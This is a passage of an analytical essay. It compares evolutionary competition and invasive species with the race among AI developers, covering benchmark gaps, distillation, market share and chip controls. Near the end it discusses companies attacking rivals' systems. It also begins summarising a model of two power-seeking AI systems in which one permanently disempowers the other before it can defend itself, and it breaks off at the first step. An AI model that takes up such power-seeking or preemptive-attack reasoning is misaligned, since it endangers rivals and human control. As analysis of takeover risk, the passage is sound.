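*Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations*, however, questions whether stable coexistence is as general as Lenski's experiment suggests. In *Two modes of evolution shape bacterial strain diversity in the mammalian gut*, *E. coli* that invaded the mouse gut sometimes split into types that lasted more than 6,000 generations, and sometimes went through one complete replacement after another. Evolution can clearly create a separate niche, but it does not do so reliably.

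### A coexistence that ended

The population in which Maddamsetti and colleagues followed the 42 mutations also split into two clades (groups that share an ancestor) soon after generation 5,000. The clades coexisted for more than 6,000 generations. One was in the majority by generation 8,000 and remained so for most of the next few thousand generations. It then crashed, recovered sharply and crashed again, and was extinct by generation 15,000.

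To find out why this took so long, the researchers competed cells from the two clades at three different starting ratios, with 12 repeats of each. Cells from generation 7,500 were evenly matched at every ratio. With cells from generation 10,000, the second clade had an advantage of 5.4 percent when it started at 10 percent of the mixture, 2.9 percent at half, and 0.9 percent at 90 percent.

A straight line through these three measurements shows how much a shrinking advantage delays a takeover:

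| Rise in share | Generations at a constant 5.4 percent | Generations with the shrinking advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 50 percent | 60 | 75 |
| 50 to 90 percent | 60 | 210 |
| 90 to 99 percent | 65 | 780 |

The last row is the least certain, because nobody measured the advantage above 90 percent. If the advantage fell slightly faster than the line shows, it would reach zero and the first clade would survive as a small minority. Someone who watched only the rise from 10 to 50 percent would hardly notice the difference between the two columns, and would probably expect a quick and total victory.

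The second clade eventually won. It accumulated at least 14 mutations, which in time gave it the advantage at every ratio, even when its rival was rare. L and S went through similar swings, but neither gained enough to eliminate the other. So protection for a rare competitor can last a very long time and still fail if the common one improves enough in ways that don't depend on how common it is.

### Why the leader at generation 500 lost

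Bacteria in the experiment can't combine their genes. If one cell acquires a useful mutation and an unrelated cell acquires another, their descendants compete, and at most one of the two mutations can take over. Biologists call this clonal interference. Both lineages may be fitter than everything that came before them, but each hinders the other's spread.

Clonal interference eliminates many lineages that at first seemed to be winning. In the three evolution experiments covered by *Whole Genome, Whole Population Sequencing*, of the mutations that became common enough to detect, 63 percent later declined from their peak and 36 percent were extinct by the end. A lineage can lose because its rival's mutation was better from the start or because the rival later acquires another beneficial mutation.

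Woods, Barrick and colleagues (2011), in *Second-Order Selection for Evolvability in a Large Escherichia coli Population*, examined a striking example of the second kind. They revived cells from generation 500 of one population and picked two from the lineage that would eventually take over and two from lineages that would die out. All four were fitter than the original ancestor, by 13 to 23 percent. But the eventual winners were 6.3 percent less fit than the eventual losers. If that gap had stayed the same, the winners would have been extinct in about 350 generations. (Starting from equal numbers, they would by then have been outnumbered about four million to one, in a population that falls to around five million every day.)

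The winners might have been lucky to get a very good mutation just in time, or they might have had better prospects all along. To find out which, Woods and colleagues started ten new populations from each of the four cells and let all 40 evolve separately for 883 generations, about as long as the lineages had originally coexisted. If the winners had just been lucky, the descendants of the eventual losers should usually have kept their lead.

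The first mutation to spread was on average 1.8 percentage points more beneficial in the winners' populations than in the losers'. The winners' descendants were still about 4.5 percent behind at that point, but after 883 generations they were 2.1 percent ahead on average. Luck also mattered, since some descendants of the losers beat some descendants of the winners.

The genetic explanation is partly known. A gene called *topA* affects how tightly a cell's DNA is coiled, and the winners and losers had different mutations in it, at neighbouring positions. Mutations in a second gene, *spoT*, later appeared in 6 of the winners' 20 populations and in none of the losers'. Woods and colleagues took the *spoT* mutation that had arisen in the original population and inserted it into both kinds of cell. It gave a large benefit to the winners but no significant benefit to the losers, because of their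 version of *topA*. The losers' *topA* mutation had helped them sooner but kept them from benefiting from one of the best later mutations. This can't be the full explanation, because 14 of the winners' 20 populations had no *spoT* mutation. A higher mutation rate doesn't explain the winners' success, since the sequenced descendants of both sides had acquired almost the same number of mutations.

The winners happened to last long enough for their better options to appear. Natural selection did not preserve them because they had better prospects. "Evolution is a mindless process. It has no foresight," Barrick told Science News in *In evolution, last really can be first*.

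The winners probably came close to dying out. Between generation 500 and the end of the replay, they gained 8.4 percentage points in fitness on the losers. At a steady pace, they would have matched the losers' fitness after about 660 generations. Starting from equal numbers, they would by then have been outnumbered about two million to one, with only a few of their cells left at each daily transfer. In the actual population, at least some of the improvement must have come earlier, or the winners would very likely have been lost.

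Ongoing improvement can also protect whoever is already established. Wong and Good (2026), in *Ecological diversification in rapidly evolving populations*, modelled large populations that live on two resources and evolve quickly. A newcomer that uses the resources in a new way has an advantage when it appears, but the residents keep improving while it is still rare. Suppose the newcomer starts out 2 percent better and the residents gain 0.01 percent per generation. Its advantage is gone after 200 generations, and its numbers relative to theirs have grown only about sevenfold, so a newcomer that began as a single cell among millions is still very rare. In the model, the newcomers that succeed either arise in an unusually fit cell or quickly pick up another good mutation. Even these usually end up with a smaller share than they would get if the residents evolved slowly. A niche therefore protects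 a latecomer less in a fast-moving contest than Chesson's condition suggests.

### Booms and busts in the wild

Introduced species sometimes become extremely common and then decline without anyone removing them. Canadian waterweed clogged British canals and rivers in the mid-19th century, then became much less of a nuisance, and botanists have never settled why. If most invaders did this, early dominance would be weak evidence of long-term dominance.

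Nobody has a trustworthy figure for how often established invaders collapse on their own. In 2004, Daniel Simberloff and Leah Gibbons looked for such cases and found many anecdotes but few well-documented collapses. Researchers had tested the cause in even fewer. *Boom-bust dynamics in biological invasions* (Strayer and colleagues, 2017) systematically reviewed the idea and concluded that researchers had rarely defined or analysed it critically.

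The usual way of measuring a bust also exaggerates it. Researchers often compare the highest count on record with the lowest count after that. Strayer and colleagues tried this on simulated data and found that it severely overestimates how often busts happen and how bad they are. Under this method, a population that fluctuates between 50 and 150 with no trend can appear to have crashed by two-thirds. Long records of many species, chosen without regard to whether they crashed, would give a better estimate, but there aren't enough of them.

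Natural enemies are the most popular explanation for the busts that do occur. An introduced species often leaves its parasites and diseases behind. Charles Mitchell and Alison Power studied 473 European plant species that had established themselves in the United States, and found that, on average, 84 percent fewer kinds of fungus and 24 percent fewer kinds of virus infected each species there than in Europe. This advantage may not last, because local enemies can adapt to the newcomer and old ones may arrive from its home range. Disease also spreads more easily in a dense population. The invader's advantage then shrinks as it becomes common, but with a delay, so its population can overshoot before it declines.

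The clearest evidence comes from tawny crazy ants, a South American species that has overrun parts of Texas. Edward LeBrun and colleagues followed 15 populations for nine years. Every population infected with a single-celled parasite declined, and 62 percent of them disappeared. The researchers then introduced infected ants at a state park where the species was abundant. The parasite spread through the whole population, which later vanished. Because the researchers introduced the parasite themselves, this is much stronger evidence than a decline that coincides with a disease.

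Giant hogweed in the Czech Republic is a milder example. Petr Dostál and colleagues compared sites that the plant had invaded at different times. The number of native species fell at first but began to recover after about 30 years, and hogweed grew less well in soil from sites it had long occupied. Harmful soil organisms might explain the poorer growth.

Enemies can bring down a dominant invader, as they clearly did with the ants, but that doesn't mean they usually will. Strayer and colleagues list many possible causes of a bust, some unrelated to invasion, such as a changing environment, and they warn that the cause is hard to infer from the shape of the decline. Many invaders have also stayed common for as long as people have observed them. Grey squirrels have been in England for about 150 years and show no sign of declining.

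### When an early lead predicts the winner

An early lead reliably predicts the eventual winner only if the leader keeps the same edge as its share grows and its rivals have as much room to improve as it does. Woods and colleagues found no sign that the leader's edge shrank as its share grew, but the leader still lost because its rival had more room to improve. With L and S, the edge did shrink, because the faster lineage fed the slower one as it spread.

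Measuring the size of the lead more carefully wouldn't have revealed either problem. Checking the first condition requires measuring the leader's edge at several different shares of the market, or of whatever else is being contested. An AI company might grow quickly while winning the customers who benefit most from its model, then slow down when it reaches those with less to gain. Its published research and cheap tools may also support competitors, much as L's acetate supports S, and followers can catch up by copying. But more users might bring in more data and revenue, and the edge would then grow with success, as it did in two of the competitions Ascensao and colleagues ran.

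The second condition is harder to check from outside. Benchmark scores measure how good a model is now, not whether its design has little room left to improve, and the developer may not know that either. A company could get ahead with a method that gives fast results and then find that the next big improvement doesn't work with that method.

A follower benefits from this only if it survives long enough. The eventual winners in Lenski's flask had about 350 generations to start closing the gap, and their better prospects would not have saved them if they had needed much longer. An AI developer with a weaker product but a more promising design has a similar deadline, which depends mainly on how long investors are willing to wait.

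## How leads among AI developers have behaved so far

AI developers release new models every few weeks and outside testers score most of them, so we can track leads and market shares somewhat as Lenski's group tracks lineages in a flask. The useful record is less than four years long, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023.

### How far behind the followers are

The leading American companies are so close in capability that testers can't reliably rank them. By the end of May 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored between 155 and 159 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI gives each score an uncertainty range of at least 10 points.

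Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further back. Epoch AI found that the best open model trailed the world's best model by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. This is a lenient test, because an open model counts as having caught up with an earlier leading model if it comes out ahead in just 5 percent of repeated resamplings of the benchmark results. If it must have the higher score outright, the gap is six months. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a gap of three months, so the gap may have grown slightly.

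Many of the best open models are Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models overlaps with the one between countries. Epoch AI finds that every model to top its index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14.

Estimates of how far a follower trails the leader depend a lot on how one converts scores into months. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that models come out at irregular intervals, so a follower's score rarely matches an earlier leader's exactly. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. The top score had risen from 150.0 (GPT-5, August 2025) to 153.5 (Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025). Kimi was eight months behind if we count from GPT-5, the last leader it beat, five if we count from Gemini 3 Pro, the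 first leader that beat it, and about seven if we draw a straight line between the two.

Other reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound much smaller. According to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), Stanford University's annual report put the American lead at 2.7 percent, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the lead at 6 percent in June 2026, after an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 percent by October. But a small percentage can correspond to a long time. Kimi K2.6 scored 5 percent lower than GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released three days later, but was still five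 to eight months behind.

The choice of tests matters at least as much. Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford's report as saying that American and Chinese models "have traded the lead multiple times since early 2025", which is inconsistent with Epoch's index. Two evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, suggest how such disagreements arise. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, estimated a lag of eight months using nine benchmarks, some of them unpublished.

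On three sets of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96 to 100 percent. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in a different programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. CAISI combined its results on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead, so its odds were about 12 times V4 Pro's. CAISI works for a government with a stake in the race, but it committed to its tests before it saw the results.

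Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, got a similarly mixed reception in July 2026. It beat Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in the text ranking of Arena, where users vote for the answer they prefer. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. But the British and American testing institutes found K3 well below the newest leading models in cybersecurity (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

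The gap between the best open models and the frontier shows no clear trend. In cybersecurity, the British institute put open models four to seven months behind, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August, and The Decoder gives six to ten months for early 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cybersecurity gap at six to seven months in October 2026. Epoch's general index moved slightly the other way. Most of the estimates in months fall between three and eight, and I'd trust the longer ones more because they come from unpublished tests, which developers have less opportunity to tune their models to.

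A lead can be dangerous even when the lag is steady. Under each of the growth laws described earlier, a follower on the same path as the leader stays the same time behind, whether the ratio of their sizes shrinks, stays constant or explodes. A follower seven months behind could therefore look equally safe in all three cases until fairly late. A lag of a few months can also include a big jump in capability. In June 2026, the best open model matched a closed model only 3.4 months older on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined benchmark score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that the open model scored 51, while Claude Fable 5, the best closed model by then, scored 60.

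### How often first place changes hands

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) traces the highest-scoring model since 2022. At first only OpenAI held the lead, with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each staying in first place for roughly a year. Anthropic and Google briefly took the lead starting around April 2024. OpenAI then released o1, the first reasoning model, which improved on its predecessors by about as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.5. Rivals had their own reasoning models within months, and since then the lead has changed more often and by smaller amounts.

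Epoch's scores show how small. First place went back and forth between OpenAI and Google four times in less than four months:

| Date | New leader | Score | Margin over the previous best |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 153.5 | 3.5 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 154.2 | 0.7 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 156.6 | 0.7 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 157.7 | 1.1 |

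Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 would also have taken first place in February if OpenAI had not released a slightly higher-scoring model on the same day. All of these margins are well within the uncertainty of the scores, so some of the changes in first place may not be real. A safer conclusion is that several companies were level and took turns releasing the newest model.

More developers can now also compete on value. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that the number of developers offering the best quality available at some price rose from two to eight in three years. A place in this group typically lasted only a few months.

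### What an edge brings in customers and money

If customers moved to whichever model was best, these small margins would produce enormous swings in market share. Demirer and colleagues found large swings, but no company taking over the market, in data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models through one connection.

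Anthropic's share of the text that OpenRouter handled peaked at 50 percent in early 2025, after it released Claude 3.5 and 3.7. Google then overtook it and reached just over 40 percent by the middle of the year. In late August, xAI took a lot of business from both with a coding model. Individual models turned over even faster. The ten most used models in December 2025 together had about 60 percent of usage, and none of them had existed in February.

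Customers also didn't all choose the best model. Programmers tended to use models close to the frontier and adopted new versions of Claude almost immediately, while people who wanted translation or role-play used much weaker models. Google led in just over half of the 12 categories of use. When Anthropic released a new model in its mid-priced Sonnet series, it mostly took usage from the previous Sonnet and had little effect on other companies.

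Individual firms use a narrower mix of models than the market as a whole. Between mid-2023 and mid-2025, the share of Azure's business customers that used more than one model in a given month rose from about 25 to 50 percent. But most of those customers still used a single model for over 90 percent of their usage, which looks more like trying out alternatives than keeping several models for different jobs. Nearly all the popular models on Azure came from OpenAI at the time, so these data are weak evidence about switching between companies. Several developers survive mainly because different customers settle on different favourites.

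An earlier study of OpenRouter, *Demand for LLMs* (2025), found that new models gain users quickly and then level off within weeks. This pattern better fits a model that quickly wins the users it suits best and then has little advantage with the rest. A model with a constant advantage would keep gaining users until it had nearly the whole market.

Extrapolating from a good year is risky for the same reason. Chinese models' share of business usage on OpenRouter rose from 4.5 percent in the first half of 2025 to a weekly peak of 46 percent by mid-2026, according to Park (2026), citing a CNBC investigation. If the log odds of that share kept rising at the same rate, it would reach 90 percent within about another year. But open models, many of them Chinese, had already risen from about 25 percent of OpenRouter's usage in January 2025 to 45 percent in August, then fallen back to 25 percent by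 December.

OpenRouter isn't typical of the whole market either. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that its five most used models in July 2026 were all Chinese. But Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, based on American companies' spending, found that only 5.8 percent of the businesses that paid for AI in June used a platform like OpenRouter. Most of the rest presumably buy directly from companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and their usage doesn't appear in OpenRouter's rankings.

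The market for running language models also seems to be moving away from a single winner. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index measures concentration by adding up the squares of all companies' market shares in percent, so a monopoly scores 10,000. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that the index for this market fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, which is like going from about two equal companies to about five.

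A capability edge still earns a lot of money while it lasts. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that coding and agentic work took Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. Demirer and colleagues found that customers pay for closed models even though open ones with the same benchmark scores were 87 percent cheaper. Part of this premium may reflect quality that benchmarks miss. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores.

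But the price of any fixed level of capability falls sharply as others reach it. A model as good as GPT-4 cost about a thousandth as much after two years. A developer therefore has to keep producing new advantages to keep charging high prices. Cheaper rivals can serve customers satisfied with last year's quality, and there are many of them because, as Axios notes, most corporate work doesn't need the smartest model available.

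### How followers catch up

Followers have stayed within months of the leaders despite having far less computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how a developer might make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. A method only narrows the gap if it helps the follower more than the leader, and most of the methods appear to do little to narrow it.

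- **Inventing better methods.** A shortage of chips pushes developers to economise, and DeepSeek has found some influential ways to do so. However, testing new ideas takes a lot of computing power too, and some inventions bring larger savings in larger training runs. Companies with plenty of chips produced most of the major advances, including reasoning models.
- **Copying published or leaked methods.** A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But a follower who learns a method on the day it comes out still needs perhaps three months for a new training run, and leaders can copy followers as well, especially if those publish their models.
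- **Hiring.** Researchers who change jobs take ideas with them, in both directions. The leaders can pay more. Early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.
- **Distillation.** A follower asks a leader's model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This clearly helps the follower more.

Distillation works well if the student is not too small. DeepSeek used its R1 model to train several smaller ones. R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems on a mathematics test. A student with nearly as many active parameters solved 72.6 percent, while one about 25 times smaller than R1 solved only 28.9 percent. Distillation also takes little data, and about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) can be enough for R1. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek of distilling from its Claude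 models, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens.

Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation can make a follower's computing power go several times as far, though probably not ten times. If the factor were five, a tenfold gap in computing power would effectively shrink to a twofold one. A distilled model may also do better on benchmarks than in general use, which could explain part of the difference between DeepSeek's own results and CAISI's. A follower that wants strong reasoning on many kinds of task probably still has to do large-scale reinforcement learning itself.

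Followers that depend on distillation can't overtake the leader by that method alone, because they learn from a model that already exists. They can stay close enough to take the lead if they then find something new. No Chinese developer has yet taken the lead on Epoch's index.

### What keeps leaders ahead

The leaders have much more money than their rivals. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in Stanford's latest figures and China's was $12.4 billion, The Next Web reports. The OECD expects the five largest American technology firms to spend $660 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, up from $400 billion in 2025. It regards today's competition between models as real but worries about the chips and cloud computing they depend on. Nvidia had about 90 percent of the market for the main type of AI chip in 2023, and three companies had 74 percent of cloud computing, so a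 company can compete fiercely in models while depending on a rival for the machines that run them.

Interconnects expects Chinese open-weight developers to face funding difficulties first, possibly before the end of 2026, with the effect on their models showing three to nine months later. It also argues that reinforcement learning has made real-world use more important for staying ahead. If so, a leading developer gains useful experience from its customers as well as revenue, and its advantage could grow with its market share.

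Chip controls are meant to slow the followers down, but their effect is hard to see so far, since the gap between American and Chinese models has not grown consistently. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that this is because the overall gap in computing power hasn't changed much either. It adds that Chinese companies could continue to get more computing power by smuggling chips or renting it through the cloud.

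Chinese companies may now find it harder to rent advanced AI chips. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for such chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, November 2026). Unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

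Slower releases would add to the lag. If a company went from releasing a model every six months to releasing one a year, the average age of its newest model would rise from three months to six. It would therefore fall a further three months behind on average, even if each new model were as close to the frontier on release day as before. The effect would be smaller for China as a whole, because several Chinese companies release models at different times.

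Nine months would be a setback, but it's well within the range of 4 to 14 months that Epoch AI has measured since 2023. The controls may matter more if they last. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, because China can't quickly make enough chips of its own. It is much less sure about what happens after that.

### Which biological pattern this resembles

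Individual AI models behave like successful mutations, in that a better version replaces its predecessor within months and is then replaced itself. Companies have behaved more like L and S, the coexisting lineages in one of Lenski's flasks. Each company has replaced its own models with better ones, but none has eliminated the others. Part of this coexistence seems to come from differences in what customers need and what they will pay, which supports the comparison.

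The other part comes from followers copying leaders and improving at similar speeds, which protects them only as long as they can keep doing both. The industry doesn't yet look like an island overrun by one invader, but it could still become one. In the growth equation, a type with a 10 percent advantage per generation takes about 46 generations to go from a 10 to a 90 percent share. If we count each new version of a company's main model as a generation, OpenAI went through five between August 2025 and April 2026, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. At that pace, that shift would take more than six years. Three or four years of coexistence are therefore weak evidence against a slow replacement, though they count against a very fast one.

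Nearly all of this evidence also concerns products, whereas a decisive strategic advantage is about power. A model that is a year out of date may be good enough for a translation company, but it might not be for a government that has to defend its networks against the newest model. The cheap models that keep weaker developers in business could therefore be of little help to a weaker state.

The conditions behind this record may also change. Epoch AI thinks that leading companies could soon use their best models to speed up their own research, which would widen the gap in capability even if the gap in computing power stayed the same. They might also keep those models private or offer them only to selected customers. Followers would then be unable to distil the newest models and outside testers would be unable to measure them, so public rankings could keep showing a close race for some time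 after the leaders had pulled ahead.

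## Outcompeting rivals compared with attacking them

AI companies have mostly tried to take customers from each other, and so far none has eliminated its main rivals that way. An actor with a decisive strategic advantage could also use force. Some introduced species compete with natives for food, light or space, and others eat or infect them, so biologists can compare how often competition and attack have each led to extinction.

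### How invaders have caused extinctions

*Species Invasions and Extinction* (Sax and Gaines, 2008) examined 204 vertebrate extinctions with listed causes. Predation, broadly defined, was the only listed cause of 69. Competition contributed to 18 and was never the only listed cause. According to *Friendly Invaders* (The New York Times, 2008), introduced predators such as foxes, cats and rats caused four-fifths of the vertebrate extinctions linked to invasive species.

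New Zealand shows the same contrast. It has lost 38 of its 91 native land birds but only 3 of about 2,000 native plants. Foreign plants are not scarce on such islands. Sax and Gaines found that oceanic islands now have about as many naturalized plant species as native ones, so the natives have had plenty of new competitors. (Introduced mammals don't deserve all the blame for the birds, because people hunted the moa to extinction.)

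The Red List, the worldwide register of threatened and extinct species, is weaker evidence than it seems against the view that most invaders leave natives alive. The 2017 edition lists alien species as a cause of 300 of 935 recent extinctions, and as the only cause of 126. These figures count how often an alien species was involved, whereas those from Sax and Gaines concern what the aliens did. A rat that eats eggs and a weed that takes light both count as alien species. The 39 plant extinctions attributed to aliens may therefore include some caused by goats, pigs or insects. Downey and Richardson (2016), in *Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions*, know of no native plant whose extinction was entirely due to alien plants, although they think alien plants are a serious threat.

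Both sets of numbers have weaknesses. The Red List gives no cause for 461 of the 935 extinctions. A single introduction can also account for much of the total. People brought the rosy wolfsnail to Pacific islands to control another snail, and it probably wiped out at least 134 native species. If the list includes all of them, this one predator accounts for about half of its 261 animal extinctions involving alien species. Competition may also be under-recorded, because it is easier to tell that a bird was eaten than why it failed to breed.

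Studies of living populations avoid some of these problems. Bradley, Laginhas and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling the abundance–impact relationship for invasive species*, combined 1,258 case studies of what happens to natives as an invader becomes more common:

| Invader's place in the food chain | Average fall in native populations | Average fall in measures of native communities, such as diversity |
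|---|---|---|
| Above the natives | 44 percent | 52 percent |
| Same level | 20 percent | 28 percent |
| Below the natives | No consistent effect | No consistent effect |

Invaders higher in the food chain did most of their damage while they were still scarce. Invaders at the same level harmed native communities roughly in proportion to their numbers, so they had to become common before the harm was large. Most of the data come from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. Ecologists also tend to study invaders that are already causing trouble, so the average newcomer probably does less harm than the invaders in these data.

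### Why predators can finish the job

Dov Sax told The New York Times, "If you can eat something, you can eat it everywhere it lives." A competitor can seldom displace a rival everywhere it lives. An imported grass, for example, may take over the good soil but grow badly on the rocky ground nearby, where the native plants survive.

Predators don't always exterminate their prey either, and the reason they sometimes do is in their diet. The growth rate of a prey population, per head, is roughly

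*r* − *aP*

where *r* is the rate without predators, *P* is the number of predators and *a* is the risk that each one adds. If the predators eat only this prey, they starve as it becomes scarce, *P* falls, and the prey can recover. Rats and cats eat many things, so their numbers may stay high while one kind of prey disappears. Suppose the prey could grow at 20 percent a year and the predators kill at a rate of 30 percent. The prey then shrinks at 10 percent a year, and 1,000 animals are down to one after about 70 years. Being rare doesn't help them unless the predators lose interest and switch to something easier to find.

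A refuge can stop the decline. Suppose there are 50 burrows that the predator can't enter, each with room for one animal. They protect 5 percent of a population of 1,000. Once the population has fallen to 150, they protect a third of it, which lowers the death rate from predation to 20 percent and stops the decline. The refuge saves the prey because it protects a larger share of them as their numbers fall. It works like the separate niches in Chesson's condition, but it protects against predation instead of competition. Bradley and colleagues mention refuges as one reason native populations might fall steeply and then level off.

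Islands often lack such places, and a species that lives on only one island has no population elsewhere that could survive. Island animals may also have no experience of the kind of predator that arrives. On Guam, the brown tree snake eliminated more than half of the native bird and lizard species. Native species can be destructive too, but the species around them have usually had a long time to adapt. In the Red List, native species are among the causes of only 28 extinctions and are never the only cause.

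A refuge can fail when the predator reaches it. In the early 1960s, rats reached Big South Cape Island, off southern New Zealand, the last home of the South Island saddleback. Conservation officers moved 36 of the birds to smaller islands without rats, and every South Island saddleback alive today descends from them. The officers also tried to move the bush wren, but it died out.

### Are extinctions from competition only slower?

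Plants can take a very long time to die out, so the small number of plant extinctions might only mean that not enough time has passed. Ecologists use the term "extinction debt" for cases where a species still survives under conditions that will eventually eliminate it.

In *Plant invasions and extinction debts*, Gilbert and Levine (2013) studied a Californian landscape where European grasses have taken over much of the ground and native plants persist in scattered patches. They found two ways the grasses can drive native plants extinct. The grasses shrink the patches, which then produce fewer seeds and lose their native populations more often. They also make it harder for seeds to travel between patches, so fewer empty patches fill up again. Even when extinction was certain, it could take hundreds of years.

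A standard model of patchy habitats shows how a doomed plant can look safe. Let *h* be the share of patches that suit the plant and *q* the share it occupies. If it colonises new patches at rate *c* and dies out in occupied ones at rate *e*, then

d*q*/d*t* = *cq*(*h* − *q*) − *eq*

and it persists only if *h* is greater than *e*/*c*. With *e* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.05 per year, it needs 40 percent of the patches to be suitable. If 60 percent are, it settles at 20 percent occupied. Now let an invader reduce the suitable share to 35 percent. The plant is certain to disappear, but it still occupies about 8 percent of patches after a century and 2 percent after four. The invader could get the same result without taking a single patch. If it only slowed the seeds, so that *c* fell to 0.03, the plant would need 67 percent of the patches and have 60.

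The argument is coherent but hard to refute, since anyone can say that the extinctions are still to come. One way to test it is to look for delayed extinctions from other causes. *Habitat fragmentation causes immediate and time-delayed biodiversity loss at different trophic levels* examined 147 remnants of European grassland. The number of long-lived specialist plants in a remnant matched the past landscape better than the current one, which suggests that some of those plants will eventually die out there. Short-lived butterflies showed no such lag over about 40 years. The cause was habitat loss rather than invasion, but the study makes long delays in plant extinctions believable.

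Downey and Richardson propose a more direct test. They divide the path to extinction into six thresholds, from a shrinking population to the loss of the last seed in storage, and find many plants that have already crossed the early ones. At New Zealand sites invaded by a foreign vine, 24 percent of the native plant species could no longer be found after 26 years. In South Africa, many native plants had fewer seeds in the soil under an Australian wattle. Downey and Richardson also counted 196 species on the Red List for which a particular alien plant was a listed threat. Of the 115 whose trend was known, 78 were declining and 6 were increasing. An extinction debt would produce this pattern, but species get onto such lists partly because they are in trouble, and the alien plant may not be the main reason.

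The rough cocklebur may be close to the last thresholds. It is native to the Old World and has almost disappeared there, while an American relative has spread widely. *Interspecific competition with the American Xanthium orientale L. as a possible cause* reports two years of garden experiments in which the native grew less and ripened fewer fruits beside the American plant. Competition could therefore have caused the decline, but hybridisation and lost habitat are also possible causes.

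There are also reasons to expect that some of these delayed extinctions will never happen. Downey and Richardson point out that an alien plant can eliminate a native species only if it invades the native's whole range, which is unlikely when the native is widespread, although several alien plants together might do it. Native plants can also adapt. *The case for character displacement in plants* describes how populations of clearweed, a small North American annual, have adapted to the soil conditions that garlic mustard creates at different stages of its invasion. At the hogweed sites described earlier, native plants began to come back after about 30 years.

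The debt argument therefore probably explains part of the gap between predators and competitors. The two still aren't equivalent, because a native species that takes 400 years to die out has that long to adapt, and people might remove the invader in the meantime.

### The squirrels and their virus

The grey squirrel's takeover from the red squirrel in England and Wales looks like a clear case of a stronger competitor winning. Greys digest acorns better than reds do and steal the reds' stored food, and fewer young reds survive where greys are common.

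Many grey squirrels carry squirrelpox, a virus that seldom harms them but kills most of the red squirrels that catch it. In 2003, Daniel Tompkins, Andrew White and Michael Boots modelled the replacement of reds in Norfolk and found that competition alone could not explain the pattern, but competition and disease together could. In 2006, Steven Rushton and colleagues found that reds had disappeared 17 to 25 times as fast where the greys carried the virus.

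Grey squirrels can probably replace reds without squirrelpox. They are doing so in northern Italy, where nobody has found the virus. The competitive edge is therefore real, but anyone who attributes the whole British takeover to it will greatly overestimate how fast it works. Reds have survived in places greys have not colonised, such as the Isle of Wight, and in northern conifer forests that suit greys poorly.

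The same mistake is possible with AI. One developer might pull away quickly because its models were better, or because it had also broken into its rivals' systems or persuaded a government to shut them down. Attacking rivals in these ways can work much faster than outcompeting them, but a small lead in model quality does not necessarily make such attacks possible.

### When an attack comes before the defence

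Growth laws and niche overlap don't matter much if the leader can disable everyone else. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this case with two AI systems that seek power and can plan strategically. The outcome depends on which system is ready first. An attack is any action that permanently disempowers a rival that has no defence in place. They define "takeoff" more narrowly than Bostrom does, and it ends once a system acts on its own and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence.

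The model has four durations: takeoff time (TT), the lag between the two systems (LT), attack time (AT) and defence time (DT).

1. The leader begins takeoff on day 0 and finishes on day TT. Its attack is ready on day TT + AT.
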